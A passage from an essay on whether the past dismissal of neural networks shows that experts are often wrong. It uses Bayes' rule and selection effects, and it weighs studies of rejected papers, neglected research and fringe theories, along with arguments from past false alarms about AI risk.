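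This explanation clears the doubters of much of the blame. They said that deep networks didn't work, which was close to true on the machines they had. Their mistake was to treat a failure on those machines as a failure of the idea. To avoid it, they would have needed some way to tell an idea that needed better hardware from one that would never work. Hooker quotes a line from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, that being too early is often "the same as being wrong". That is often true for a researcher deciding what to work on this year, but the difference is crucial for someone forecasting the next twenty years.

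Researchers in the 1990s could have trained networks of several sizes on the computers they had and plotted how the results changed with size, as Andrew Ng's colleagues did before 2010. The range of sizes would have been narrow and the curve might have misled people, but it would have given them a better basis for debate than convexity.

### What earlier acceptance could have changed

Gwern thinks the neglect was close to unavoidable. He argues that very general methods do worst when computers are weak and data is scarce, and that researchers can then always get better results by building in some knowledge of the problem. The general method loses to its rivals, attracts little research and so looks useless, and eventually nobody takes its supporters' projections seriously. In his account, this changes when hardware becomes so cheap that people with almost no funding can afford all the failed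 experiments that precede a success.

He concludes that neural networks could not have triumphed in the 1970s. He thinks that introducing backpropagation in the 1950s, or convolutional networks in the 1970s, would have changed little, because nobody could have run networks large enough to benefit. *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* supports his view, arguing that computing infrastructure and software have constrained progress in the field for decades.

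This is convincing for the 1970s but less so for the years after 2000. Gwern himself thinks that someone who already knew the right techniques could have produced impressive demonstrations on supercomputers quite a few years earlier, but that finding the techniques required many failures on those same expensive machines. If so, more money would have helped by paying for more failures. Some of the missing techniques also required no new chips. AlexNet used a very simple kind of unit, which passes on a positive signal unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Hinton and a student published a paper on the benefits of such units only in 2010, and a larger field might have adopted them sooner.

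Data collection was harder to speed up. Fei-Fei Li's team calculated that a group of students would need more than 18 years to select and label the ImageNet pictures. The work took two years because Amazon had recently opened an online marketplace where the team could hire thousands of people for small tasks. Li also met resistance. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far, and when she presented ImageNet in 2009, the conference gave her a poster instead of a talk. She says that people at the time "did not believe in data". If researchers had expected neural networks to improve with more examples, they would have had a much stronger reason to collect them.

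In late 2006, Nvidia released the software that opened its graphics chips to general use. Amazon's marketplace had existed for only a year or two by then. If the whole field had been enthusiastic about neural networks, something like AlexNet might have appeared in 2008 or 2009 instead of 2012, but it could hardly have appeared in 2000. On this rough estimate, the exclusion delayed the field by three or four years. That is a real loss, but much smaller than the "lost decades" Hooker describes, which were mostly due to limited hardware.

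### How much got published anyway

The anonymous computer vision researcher said that until 2010 nobody who admitted to making a neural network could publish a paper. Hinton's publication record contradicts a literal reading of this. ML Anthology's *Hinton, Geoffrey E* lists at least one NIPS paper by him for every year from 1997 to 2010, and fifteen entries for 2009 and 2010 alone: seven at NIPS, four at the International Conference on Machine Learning, three at the two main computer vision conferences and one at a conference on reasoning under uncertainty. One of the fifteen is the summary of a workshop whose organisers included Hinton, LeCun and Bengio.

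In 2007 the group held its own meeting in a Vancouver hotel after NIPS refused its papers, but NIPS accepted two of Hinton's papers that year, including one with "Deep Belief Nets" in its title. In 2009 Hinton emailed Nvidia to say that he had just told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy its cards, and asked for a free one. Nvidia said no, but an audience of that size shows that Hinton wasn't shut out of his field.

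Hinton was the most famous member of the group, though, so we can't tell from his record how an unknown student would have fared. The titles also suggest that the pressure was real. The words "neural network" appear in a 1998 title in the list, then not again until 2011. In between, the papers are about Boltzmann machines, belief nets, products of experts and graphical models. Hinton may simply have been working on something else, or he may have chosen these terms to get past reviewers, which would fit what Simard and colleagues reported in 2003 about titles and acceptance at NIPS.

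The second explanation is at least partly true, and it affects what AlexNet proved. A Boltzmann machine learns the patterns in its examples without anyone supplying the right answers. In a 2007 lecture at Google, Hinton described a related approach to handwriting. A network first learned to compress each image through a narrow middle layer and then reproduce it. A smaller network then learned from labelled examples which digit each image showed. AlexNet skipped the first stage and learned directly from labelled photographs by backpropagation, on a far larger scale.

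LeCun's work was much closer to the winning entry. *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* says that AlexNet's design and training method would have been "extremely recognizable" to the LeCun of 1989. In the computer vision researcher's account of the 2012 announcement, Li asked LeCun whether the new models were so different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun replied that they were exactly the same.

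The success of 2012 belonged to one kind of neural network, so it doesn't vindicate the whole family of methods. A reviewer who turned down one of LeCun's convolutional networks in 2005 had rejected something close to the method that succeeded in 2012, but one who turned down a Boltzmann machine that year may have made no mistake.

### An older rejection and its official history

When neural network researchers complained of exclusion around 2000, they already had a story about an earlier exclusion. In the usual version, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book ended most research on neural networks by proving that they couldn't work, and a few people who still believed in them carried on until the field revived in the 1980s.

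The sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, drew on interviews and letters from people involved and found a more complicated sequence of events. Researchers working on perceptrons, the single-layer networks of the time, were already in trouble by the mid-1960s. They knew that extra layers would remove some of the most important limits, but they couldn't find a good way to train them. One leading group moved to engineering applications and another to a robot project based on symbolic AI. Minsky and Papert's criticisms had circulated for years and contributed to the crisis, but the field was already shrinking by the time their book came out. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, the early AI researcher Nils Nilsson also says the main reason for the decline was that nobody could train networks with several layers.

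The proofs in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* were about single-layer networks. For deeper networks, the two offered only what Olazaran (1996) calls a pessimistic "intuitive judgement". But people came to believe that Minsky and Papert had disproved the whole approach. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran argues that this official history took hold because symbolic AI was establishing itself as the legitimate approach, with its own system for distributing money and authority. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, their supporters rewrote this history.

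In 1988, Papert told the new version as a fairy tale. Neural networks are Snow White, and he and Minsky are the huntsman sent to kill her on behalf of a jealous sister, symbolic AI, who wants the Defense Department's money for herself. He says the movement's "sustaining myth" is that later discoveries made networks vastly more powerful. He also admits to "some hostility" behind the book, and to having thought neural networks were wasting research money. But he says that more than half of the book reports findings in perceptrons' favour, and that he and Minsky wanted to learn which tasks the networks were good for.

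Papert was defending his reputation, so his account needs as much caution as Bengio's or LeCun's. He was also wrong to call the power of the new networks "seriously exaggerated", at least in the long run. Still, his admission goes against his interest, which makes it useful support for the charge that motives other than evidence played a part in the 1960s. Olazaran's research shows that the technical difficulties were also real.

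Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020) explains Olazaran's distinction between two ways of discussing a scientific dispute. Researchers with a practical interest in the disputed result treat it as open and argue about the details. People less directly involved use an official history in which the dispute is settled and its meaning is agreed. Nearly everyone who cites the exclusion of neural networks in an argument about AI today is using the winners' official history.

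Cardon and colleagues take a similar sociological view. In their account, the connectionists won partly by replacing mathematical elegance with "a new referee", the accuracy of predictions on large amounts of real data. They describe this as the result of long and deliberate work, with help from companies that had the data. Both sides in such a dispute choose standards that suit them, but an error count on photographs not used in training is much harder to influence than a judgment of elegance. AlexNet's official lead of nearly eleven points left little room for interpretation.

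### What rests on the winners' memories

Some of the evidence comes from records made for other purposes. The contest results, the check readers, the lists of accepted papers and the 2003 remark about titles either predate the fame of the exclusion story or don't depend on anyone's memory. They establish that neural networks were unfashionable, that they worked on digits, that some prominent researchers published regularly, and that a paper's subject was associated with its chances of acceptance.

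The evidence for why the papers were rejected is weaker. People said years later, after their side had won, that reviewers refused papers because of their topic and cared only about convexity, and that students were afraid to work on neural networks. Cardon and colleagues add less independent support than they seem to, because they describe all three of their anonymous interviewees as participants in the revival of neural networks. One of the three, who recalled that nobody wanted to eat with LeCun, had once shared the majority's view, but a convert may exaggerate how foolish that view was.

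Their citation counts don't rely on memory. The researchers compared about 106,000 publications that mention terms such as "artificial neural network" or "perceptron" with about 66,000 that mention terms such as "expert system". The counts show neural networks overtaking symbolic AI in the 1990s, but not how they fared against support vector machines, the rival that reviewers in 2000 preferred.

Reviewers who rejected papers on neural networks and still think they were right are missing from this history. Some of those papers must have been bad, as in any field, and nobody has a reason to tell stories about them. If the conferences kept their old reviews, someone could check whether papers on neural networks needed better results than other papers to be accepted.

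## Probability: how much one vindicated idea can show

Even if those old reviews turned up and proved that reviewers in 2000 had treated neural networks unfairly, a listener would still have to decide how much this should change their view of another idea that experts dismiss today. Probability theory shows that discrediting the experts usually does no more than return the idea to the probability it had before they dismissed it, and that a single case does little to discredit them.

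### The chance that a dismissed idea is right

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Take the share of all ideas that are right and multiply it by how often experts dismiss right ideas. This gives the share of ideas that are both right and dismissed. Do the same for the wrong ideas. To get the chance that a dismissed idea is right, divide the first result by the sum of the two. In symbols, with R for right, W for wrong and D for dismissed:

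P(R | D) = P(R) × P(D | R) / [P(R) × P(D | R) + P(W) × P(D | W)]

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(D | R) is the chance that experts dismiss an idea given that it is right. P(R) is the base rate, the share of right ideas in the whole class before anyone asks an expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) applies the same formula to medical tests, which play the role that experts play here. Doctors know how common a disease is and how often sick and healthy people test positive.

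In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 unorthodox ideas are right. Experts dismiss 95% of the 980 wrong ideas, which is 931. They are fairly good at recognising right ideas and dismiss only 30% of those, which is 6. Of the 937 dismissed ideas, 6 are right, so a dismissed idea has a 0.64% chance of being right, about a third of the 2% base rate.

Now suppose the history of neural networks persuades a listener that experts are much worse than this at recognising right ideas.

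| Share of right ideas that experts dismiss | Right ideas dismissed | Wrong ideas dismissed | Chance that a dismissed idea is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 931 | 0.64% |
| 60% | 12 | 931 | 1.27% |
| 95% | 19 | 931 | 2.00% |
| 100% | 20 | 931 | 2.10% |

If the experts dismiss 60% of right ideas, the chance that a dismissed idea is right doubles, but it is still lower than if nobody had asked them. At 95%, they dismiss right and wrong ideas equally often, so their dismissal carries no information. Discrediting the experts completely therefore only brings the chance back to the base rate of 2%.

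A dismissed idea is more likely to be right than the base rate only if experts dismiss a larger share of right ideas than of wrong ones. They do in the last row of the table, but the gain is tiny because they also dismiss nearly all the wrong ideas. For a dismissed idea to be probably right, experts who dismissed all 20 right ideas would have to dismiss fewer than 20 of the 980 wrong ones. They would then be accepting about 98% of the wrong ideas, which critics of the reviewers of 2000 don't usually accuse them of doing.

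Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2007 post, "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence". A later summary, *seq rerun reversed stupidity is not intelligence*, gives the example that a great fool saying the sun is shining doesn't make it dark outside. People with ordinary bad judgement aren't wrong consistently enough for you to learn much by believing the opposite of what they say.

Evidence can favour a claim and still leave it unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* gives the example of Joe, who tests positive for heroin and belongs to a population in which 3% use it. The test detects 95% of users and wrongly flags 10% of non-users, so a positive result is 9.5 times as probable for a user as for a non-user. This figure is called the likelihood ratio. The result raises the chance that Joe uses heroin from 3% to 22.7%, so he probably doesn't.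 If dismissal by experts were equally strong evidence in favour of an idea, it would raise the probability of one of the invented ideas from 2% to about 16%.

An advocate can object that 2% is much too low for an idea that serious researchers support, and may well be right. If 300 of the 1,000 ideas were right, a dismissed idea would have a 12% chance of being right when experts dismiss 30% of the right ones, 21% when they dismiss 60%, and 30% when they dismiss 95%. The highest possible probability rises with the base rate, so an advocate who wants a high probability has to argue for a high base rate.

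### What one more failure adds

The listener doesn't know exactly how often experts dismiss correct ideas, and the story of neural networks is supposed to be evidence about that rate. How much they learn from it depends on what they already knew.

Statisticians often describe this kind of uncertainty with a beta distribution. Beta(3,7) represents roughly what someone would know after seeing experts dismiss three correct ideas and accept seven. The average estimate of the share of correct ideas that experts dismiss is then 3/10, or 30%. One more wrongly dismissed idea makes it Beta(4,7) and raises the average to 4/11, or about 36%. Using 36% instead of 30% in the first example raises the chance that a dismissed idea is right from 0.64% to about 0.78%.

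Someone with less experience of experts should change their estimate more. If they began by treating every dismissal rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, their average estimate of the rate would rise from 50% to 67%, and the chance that a dismissed idea is right would rise from 1.06% to 1.41%. For someone who had already seen a hundred cases, thirty of them failures, that chance would rise from 0.64% to 0.66%.

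It is reasonable to give the neural network case extra weight in debates about AI because it comes from the same field. If experts in machine learning have their own habits of judgement, a listener's experience of doctors or geologists is less relevant, and the listener should start closer to the first of those two people. But this doesn't change the limit on how much one case can show.

### How people choose their examples

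Even the small change from 0.64% to 0.78% is too large. It would be correct if someone had drawn neural networks at random from all the ideas that turned out to be right and then looked up what experts had said about them, but people tell the story because the experts were wrong.

Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* uses a coin to show why this matters. The coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky writes that the chance that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If they had decided in advance to report the results of those three flips, the chance is 89%. If they were always going to report three heads whenever there were at least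 three, it is 59%. If they reported every head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 6%.

People who use the exclusion argument are like the speaker who picks out heads. Suppose a field has had 20 right but unorthodox ideas. If its experts dismiss 30% of such ideas, the chance that they dismissed at least one is

1 − 0.7^20 = 99.9%

If they dismiss 60%, the chance is even closer to 100%. A critic looking for an embarrassing example was almost certain to find one whether the experts were fairly good or quite bad, so finding one is weak evidence of which they were. A randomly drawn idea would have been more useful, because the worse experts are twice as likely to have dismissed it.

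*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) proves a result of the same form for statistical tests. A biased reporter has N measurements of something that has no real effect, and each has a chance α of looking significant by luck. The reporter can find at least one significant-looking measurement with probability 1 − (1 − α)^N, which is 99.4% for 100 measurements at the usual 5% threshold.

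*Accounting for sample selection in Bayesian analyses* (2017) derives the standard correction for experiments that miss part of what they are designed to detect. The calculation has to include the probability that a case would get into the sample. If people retell only the experts' failures, every case a listener hears will be a failure, however good the experts are, so the estimate should stay at 30%. If people sometimes retell successes but are a hundred times as likely to retell a failure, the likelihood ratio between bad experts (who fail 60% of the time) and fairly good ones (who fail 30% of the time) drops from 2 to about 1.02.

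*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's argument that selection should have no effect on this kind of reasoning, because a Bayesian's conclusions already take all the data into account. That argument applies only to someone who has all the data, so a listener who has heard only one story also needs to know how the storyteller chose it.

The same paper describes a distinction, due to Mandel and Rinott, between experiments that all share one rate of success and experiments that each have their own independent rate. Choosing a case by its outcome requires a correction only if the rate is shared. Anyone who uses the exclusion of neural networks to discredit experts on another question is assuming a shared rate, some general tendency to dismiss good ideas, and so has to correct for selection. They could avoid the correction by saying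 that each question has its own rate, but then the neural network case would be no evidence about any other question.

Yudkowsky warns readers not to ignore every inconvenient fact on the grounds that someone selected it. Somebody who already knows the arguments on both sides can't dismiss a new one just because an opponent chose it. The details of the neural network case can also be informative, even though its existence isn't. Some reviewers apparently rejected neural networks with objections about convexity that no result could answer. If experts today reject an idea on similar grounds, that is a reason to doubt their verdict, and a critic can establish that they did so by reading what they wrote.

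### When experts would say the same thing either way

Gwern complains that AI researchers would make the same public statements whether or not AI was going to cause a catastrophe. If experts are equally likely to offer reassurance in both cases, its likelihood ratio is one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence has to discriminate between a claim's being true and its being false. This reassurance doesn't, so a listener who thought the chance of catastrophe was 10% before hearing it should still think so afterwards. The fact that the reassurance is uninformative is no reason to raise the estimate.

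This helps people who warn of catastrophe when their opponents rely on reassurance, because it removes one of their opponents' arguments. But a listener's 10% estimate still needs other grounds, and an estimate that was 0.1% stays at 0.1%.

The claim would also undermine experts' warnings, which these critics may not want. If experts are equally likely to reassure the public in both cases, they are also equally likely not to, so a warning from one of them would be no better evidence than the reassurance. Someone who believes this about AI researchers in general can't treat Geoffrey Hinton's warning as evidence unless they have some reason to think that he responds to the facts and his colleagues don't.

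A less extreme version seems more plausible. Suppose an expert would reassure the public 95% of the time if AI was safe and 80% of the time if it was dangerous. One reassurance then lowers a listener's estimate of the danger only from 10% to about 8.6%. The expert would warn the public 5% of the time if AI was safe and 20% of the time if it was dangerous, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the estimate from 10% to about 31%. These numbers are invented too, but a statement is more informative whenever the speaker has strong reasons to say the opposite.

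Many weak reassurances could still add up. If ten of those experts reached their views independently and all offered reassurance, the estimate would fall from 10% to about 2%. But researchers who share teachers, conferences and employers are not truly independent. The value of an expert consensus therefore depends on how its members formed their opinions, as well as on how many there are.

### Galileo and the single counterexample

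The crudest version of the exclusion argument is called the Galileo gambit. Logically Fallacious' *Galileo Fallacy* defines it as the claim that an idea must be true, or deserves more credibility, because people forbid or mock it. The name comes from the Roman Catholic Church's persecution of Galileo for arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun. The website's example is a couple who believe that Elvis Presley is living on another planet.

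Estimating by Bayes' rule how likely a mocked idea is to be right requires counting both the mocked ideas that were right and those that were wrong. The Galileo gambit leaves out the wrong ones. Neural networks and the motion of the Earth are two mocked ideas that turned out to be right, but we can't tell from them how many others were wrong. Galileo also had telescope observations, and his opponents' hostility didn't make them any stronger as evidence.

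The website's definition is a little too broad, however, because it treats "should be given more credibility" as the same mistake as "must be true". A listener who has trusted experts too much should give a dismissed idea somewhat more credibility, up to the base rate, after learning how often experts dismiss good ideas. The mistake is to think that mockery itself is evidence for the idea, or that one famous case is enough to show how often experts go wrong.

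Neural networks conclusively refute one claim, that a confident field can't be wrong. They refute it even though the critic went looking for a failure, because a single exception makes a general rule false. In the invented example, a person who believed this rule would think that experts dismiss 0% of right ideas, so a dismissed idea would have no chance of being right. After learning about neural networks, they would have to give it some chance.

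In a 2024 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander thought that using examples this way could make people only slightly more humble, because few of them claim to be absolutely certain. Similarly, pointing out that somebody once won the lottery doesn't make a ticket holder more hopeful, because they already know that winning is possible.

### The argument from past false alarms

Alexander's essay was mainly about the opposite argument, that AI will be harmless because people once worried about something else that turned out to be harmless. His example was coffee, and he called the supposed disaster the "coffeepocalypse". The blogger algon33 says Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee.

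The political scientist John Mueller (2026) gives a more serious version in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. He quotes a British prime minister who predicted after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and H.G. Wells, who declared after the Second that the end of everything we call life was close. In 1979 another political scientist, Hans Morgenthau, said the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war. Mueller sees the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade as the latest of these extravagant concerns.

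This has the same weakness as the exclusion argument. Mueller selected alarms that came to nothing, and a century of speeches was bound to contain some. Alexander lists dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco and lead in petrol. He argues that anyone applying a general rule about panics has to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts anyone has. For extinction, a historian can only compile false alarms, since nobody would be left to record a true one.

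Alexander noticed that he had once accepted an argument of the same form from the side he agreed with. Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of releasing atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had taken this as a useful warning against being sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But one mistaken claim of impossibility is no stronger evidence than one false alarm, and people have also correctly called things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

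Lists of false alarms also tend to be less accurate than they look. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. It counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if the authorities had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least high confidence, that the risk didn't exist. Four cases qualified, including the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976 and the warning labels on the sweetener saccharin. The risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases, and the evidence was still uncertain in another third.

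The result shows that people who compile lists of false alarms often include dangers that were real or that nobody has ruled out. It doesn't show that false alarms are rare, because the definition leaves out any alarm that regulators ignored, such as the mistaken belief that a childhood vaccine causes autism or the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with neglected dangers, but a collection of alleged false alarms can't establish that comparison.

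The fears about coffee were partly right too. Some people feared that coffee houses would be used to plot revolution, and algon33 points out that they were. algon33 also argues that machines did put textile workers out of work. The post scores some other predictions too generously, such as the claim that television destroyed people's ability to read complex books, for which it offers no evidence. But many warnings combine a correct prediction with an exaggerated one, and counting each warning as simply true or false hides this.

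False alarms should still reduce trust in the people who raise them, by an amount that depends on how likely they said the event was. Alexander's *against the generalized anti caution* compares a theory that each new weapon the United States gives Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike with a theory that the chance is zero. If the two theories start out equally likely and three new weapons provoke no strike, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. If that theory had put the chance at 90% per weapon, its probability would have fallen to 0.1%.

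He also describes a patient who takes increasing doses of an untested drug while the doctor warns each time that the next may not be safe. The patient survives 100, 250 and 500 milligrams, decides that the doctor is a fraud, and dies after taking 1,000. Alexander thinks warnings about AI are like this, because successive models are more powerful and it would be surprising if none ever became dangerous. Someone who doubts that AI will become dangerous at any level of capability won't accept the comparison, but they would have to argue for that view directly, since surviving the earlier doses doesn't support it.

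By this standard, Mueller's examples are strong evidence against Morgenthau, who called nuclear war unavoidable. They are much weaker evidence against someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% over the next decade. If that estimate and an estimate of zero started out equally likely to be right, ten years without a catastrophe would lower the probability that the 10% estimate was right only from 50% to about 47%.

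## Comparative evidence: what became of other rejected ideas

Nobody has measured what share of rejected ideas turn out to be right. The 2% in the Bayes' rule examples was invented, and people who write about the question mostly guess. For example, the biologist Heather Heying, defending unorthodox views about Covid, wrote that for every Pasteur there must be thousands of people whose ideas didn't work out. Browne and Kavanagh, in *You're probably not Galileo*, think Heying is wrong about Covid but agree on this point, and add that cranks are "legion".

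A study that followed a large set of rejected ideas until their fate was clear would give the figure without Bayes' rule. Researchers have done this for rejected papers, which are much easier to count than ideas.

### Studies that start from every submission

Kyle Siler and colleagues traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the journals published 62 of them and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared elsewhere. The 62 received more citations on average than the 757, so the editors could tell good papers from bad ones to some extent. But editors had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

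The journals rejected all of the top 14 papers, but only about 1.5% of the papers they rejected ended up in the top 14, and that second figure is the one that matters to someone whose paper has been rejected. The journals also had so few places that if they had picked 62 manuscripts by lottery, they would have had a 41% chance of missing all 14. The editor of the *British Medical Journal* also pointed out that a journal may reject an excellent paper because it falls outside the journal's subject.

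The 1.5% figure depends on the cutoff. Counting the top 50 papers instead of the top 14 would have given a higher figure. Other studies use different cutoffs, so their results cannot be averaged. *Outcome of Manuscripts Rejected From Intensive Care Medicine* examined 983 manuscripts and found that other journals published 485 of them. Only 13 of those 485 received more than five citations in the year the study examined, compared with 80 of the 110 papers that *Intensive Care Medicine* had published.

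Some of that gap may be an effect of the rejection, because a paper attracts more citations in a prominent journal than it would elsewhere. The economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna reduced this problem by comparing rejected papers with one another. Clancy explains in *What does peer review know?* that the rejected papers reviewers had liked better later received more citations.

In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) sided with the editors after a survey of authors that covered 10,580 ecology papers. Of the papers that one journal rejected and a less prominent one then published, only 3.8% received more citations than the median paper in the journal that rejected them. The survey included only papers that were eventually published, so this figure excludes work that never appeared. If most of that work was poor, the true share is below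 3.8%.

For AI, the best evidence comes from the NeurIPS conference, formerly called NIPS. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the 2014 conference, which they had chaired and which had accepted 414 of 1,678 submissions. They searched for all 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, of which 427 had appeared at other conferences or in journals. Some had hundreds or thousands of citations, and the most cited had more than all but two of the accepted papers. Rejected papers with higher review scores tended to receive somewhat more citations (a correlation of 0.22), but there was no significant relationship among accepted papers, so reviewers could recognise weak papers but couldn't tell which of the good ones would matter.

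They had also sent 166 of the submissions to two committees. One committee accepted 44 of them, and the other accepted only 22 of those 44. Many rejected papers had therefore just been unlucky. The exclusion argument is about dismissal by a field, and rejection by a conference is poor evidence of that. A field dismisses an idea when papers on it keep being rejected for the same reason, and none of these studies tracked whether that happened.

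Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tried to measure something closer to changing a field's direction. The study covers 36,113 submissions to another leading AI conference between 2017 and 2025. It uses citations to compare the earlier work each paper built on with the later work that built on the paper. A large difference suggests that the paper sent research in a new direction. Reviewers' scores were almost uncorrelated with this measure, and its average was about the same for accepted and rejected papers.

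If that is right, a paper rejected by this conference is as likely to redirect research as any other submission. But the measure has problems. It gave no score to 38% of the submissions, and the papers that Huang couldn't match to citation records were mostly rejected papers that their authors had never posted elsewhere. It also ranked a prize-winning paper on diffusion models, now a standard way of generating images, below almost three quarters of the papers it scored.

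### Collections of famous rejections

The best-known evidence against reviewers comes from Gans and Shepherd (1994), who asked the world's leading economists to describe times when journals had rejected their work. Their paper, *How Are the Mighty Fallen*, drew on more than sixty responses, including fifteen from Nobel Prize winners. A post by Nielsen with the same title describes some of these rejections. Three journals turned down George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'", which later won him a Nobel Prize, and the paper that introduced the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options was rejected twice. In Akerlof's own account, reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, the first journal's editor explained that it didn't publish papers on such trivial subjects.

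We can't tell from these essays how often a rejected paper is a classic, because nobody asked for essays from economists whose papers deserved to be rejected. Suppose journals had rejected 60 classics. Gans and Shepherd would have received the same essays whether the journals had rejected 600 papers in total or 60,000, but a rejected paper's chance of being a classic would be 10% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

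The essays do show that even the best researchers often have papers rejected. Paul Krugman estimated that journals rejected 60% of his papers on the first try. A reader of Nielsen's post pointed out that some of the papers may have improved between rejection and publication, so the first journal might have been right to reject the version it saw.

*ReviewGuard* (2026) gives examples of AI papers that reviewers rejected and other researchers later cited heavily, such as MMBench, which has 1,618 citations. It warns that such examples don't establish that the original reviews were mistaken. MMBench is a test for models that handle both images and text, and researchers cite a test whenever they use it. Citations show that a paper was useful or well known, but not that its claims were true, since many researchers may cite a false claim to refute it.

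### Papers that waited decades

Researchers sometimes overlook an important paper for years. *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004) examined all 450,000 research and review articles in a large index for 1980, looking for papers that were rarely cited for five years and then heavily cited over the next fifteen. It found 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000. *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* (Bornmann, Ye and Ye, 2018) adjusted for the citation habits of each field and found 315 such papers among 5.37 million, about 0.6 in every 10,000.

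Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, seem to contradict this, because they conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional. They studied 22.4 million papers with at least one citation and gave each a score, the beauty coefficient B. To calculate it, draw a straight line on a graph from the number of citations in the paper's first year to the number in its best year. Then add up how far the paper fell below the line each year:

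B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t, ℓ_t is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the year with the most citations. Dividing by c_t (or by 1, if c_t is zero) lowers the score of a paper that was already being cited. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. A paper with no citations until a peak of 20 in year 10 scores 90, and one with the same peak in year 20 scores 190. The highest score was 11,600, for a 1906 chemistry paper whose citations began to rise sharply in 2002.

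The scores form a continuous range with no gap between ordinary and neglected papers, so the number that count as neglected depends on the cut-off. A strict cut-off like Glänzel and Garfield's gives a very small number. The two studies differ more over the definition of "exceptional" than over the facts.

Ke and colleagues also found that recognition often came from other disciplines, which supplied at least three quarters of the citations for about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores. Researchers in the original field may have been right that they had little use for such a paper. Albert Einstein co-wrote one of the highest-scoring papers, a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics, so an author's fame didn't prevent neglect either.

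The exclusion argument depends on the share of neglected papers that succeeded, but the researchers calculated these figures as shares of all papers. A neglected paper also isn't the same as a rejected one. Neural networks might not have counted as neglected, because by the mid-1990s they already had a large and widely cited literature.

### Gradowski's fringe theories

The philosopher Laura Gradowski studies whole theories, which are closer to what people have in mind when they cite neural networks. *Fringe Theories* (Gradowski 2024) argues that scientists' intolerance of fringe theories harms science, and supports this with a long list of theories that experts ridiculed and later accepted.

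One rejected idea was that birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field. A naturalist proposed it in 1859, and in 1879 a famous biologist called it absurd in *Nature*. Experimenters tried methods such as giving a carrier pigeon a magnet and found no effect. Nobody knew how an animal could detect such a weak field, and by the 1950s there was evidence that birds steer by the sun and stars. In 1966, Wolfgang Wiltschko and Friedrich Merkel used electric coils to shift magnetic north around caged robins, and the birds changed direction to match.

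Geologists mocked continental drift for half a century before accepting it around 1967. Fifteen journals rejected Lynn Margulis's paper on the origin of complex cells. Sailors reported glowing "milky seas" 235 times between 1915 and 1993, and scientists routinely dismissed the reports as hallucinations until 2005, when researchers found a milky sea in old satellite images.

Gradowski concludes that scientists should become more tolerant, meaning that they should let people investigate a theory without ridicule or obstruction. She stresses that tolerating a theory doesn't require believing it. To the objection that this would waste money, she replies that independent researchers usually pay for fringe work themselves, while mainstream teams waste a good deal of money duplicating each other's studies. She accepts that tolerance can also do harm, and gives the example of South Africa, where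 mainstream estimates attribute hundreds of thousands of deaths to the government's openness to the theory that no virus causes AIDS.

The cases show that experts sometimes ridicule true theories and that this can delay research. It is harder to say how much of the delay ridicule caused. Satellites had to exist before anyone could find a milky sea in their images, and the early experiments on birds did fail. She also chose only theories that had succeeded, and she concedes that "in the vast majority of cases" fringe theories seem to fail.

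She adds that we can't infer much from those failures, because a theory that nobody will fund or publish is likely to fail whether or not it is true. This is a fair point, and if anyone measured the success rate of fringe theories, the result might understate the true rate. But her point leaves the true rate unknown and gives no reason to think it is high.

Neural networks also probably do not belong on her list. She measures how fringe a theory is by its absence from the field's journals, its focus on anomalies, and the number of scientific norms it breaks, such as the norms that a theory should have evidence specialists accept and come from someone with the right training. Around 2000, the leading neural network researchers were professors who ran controlled experiments and published regularly. A success rate for fringe theories would have to include theories about lost Atlantis and the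 idea that water keeps a trace of substances once dissolved in it. It would be unfair to apply that rate to neural networks, or to most of the minority views that AI researchers hold today. It would be fairer to compare them with other serious research programmes in AI.

### AI ideas that are still waiting

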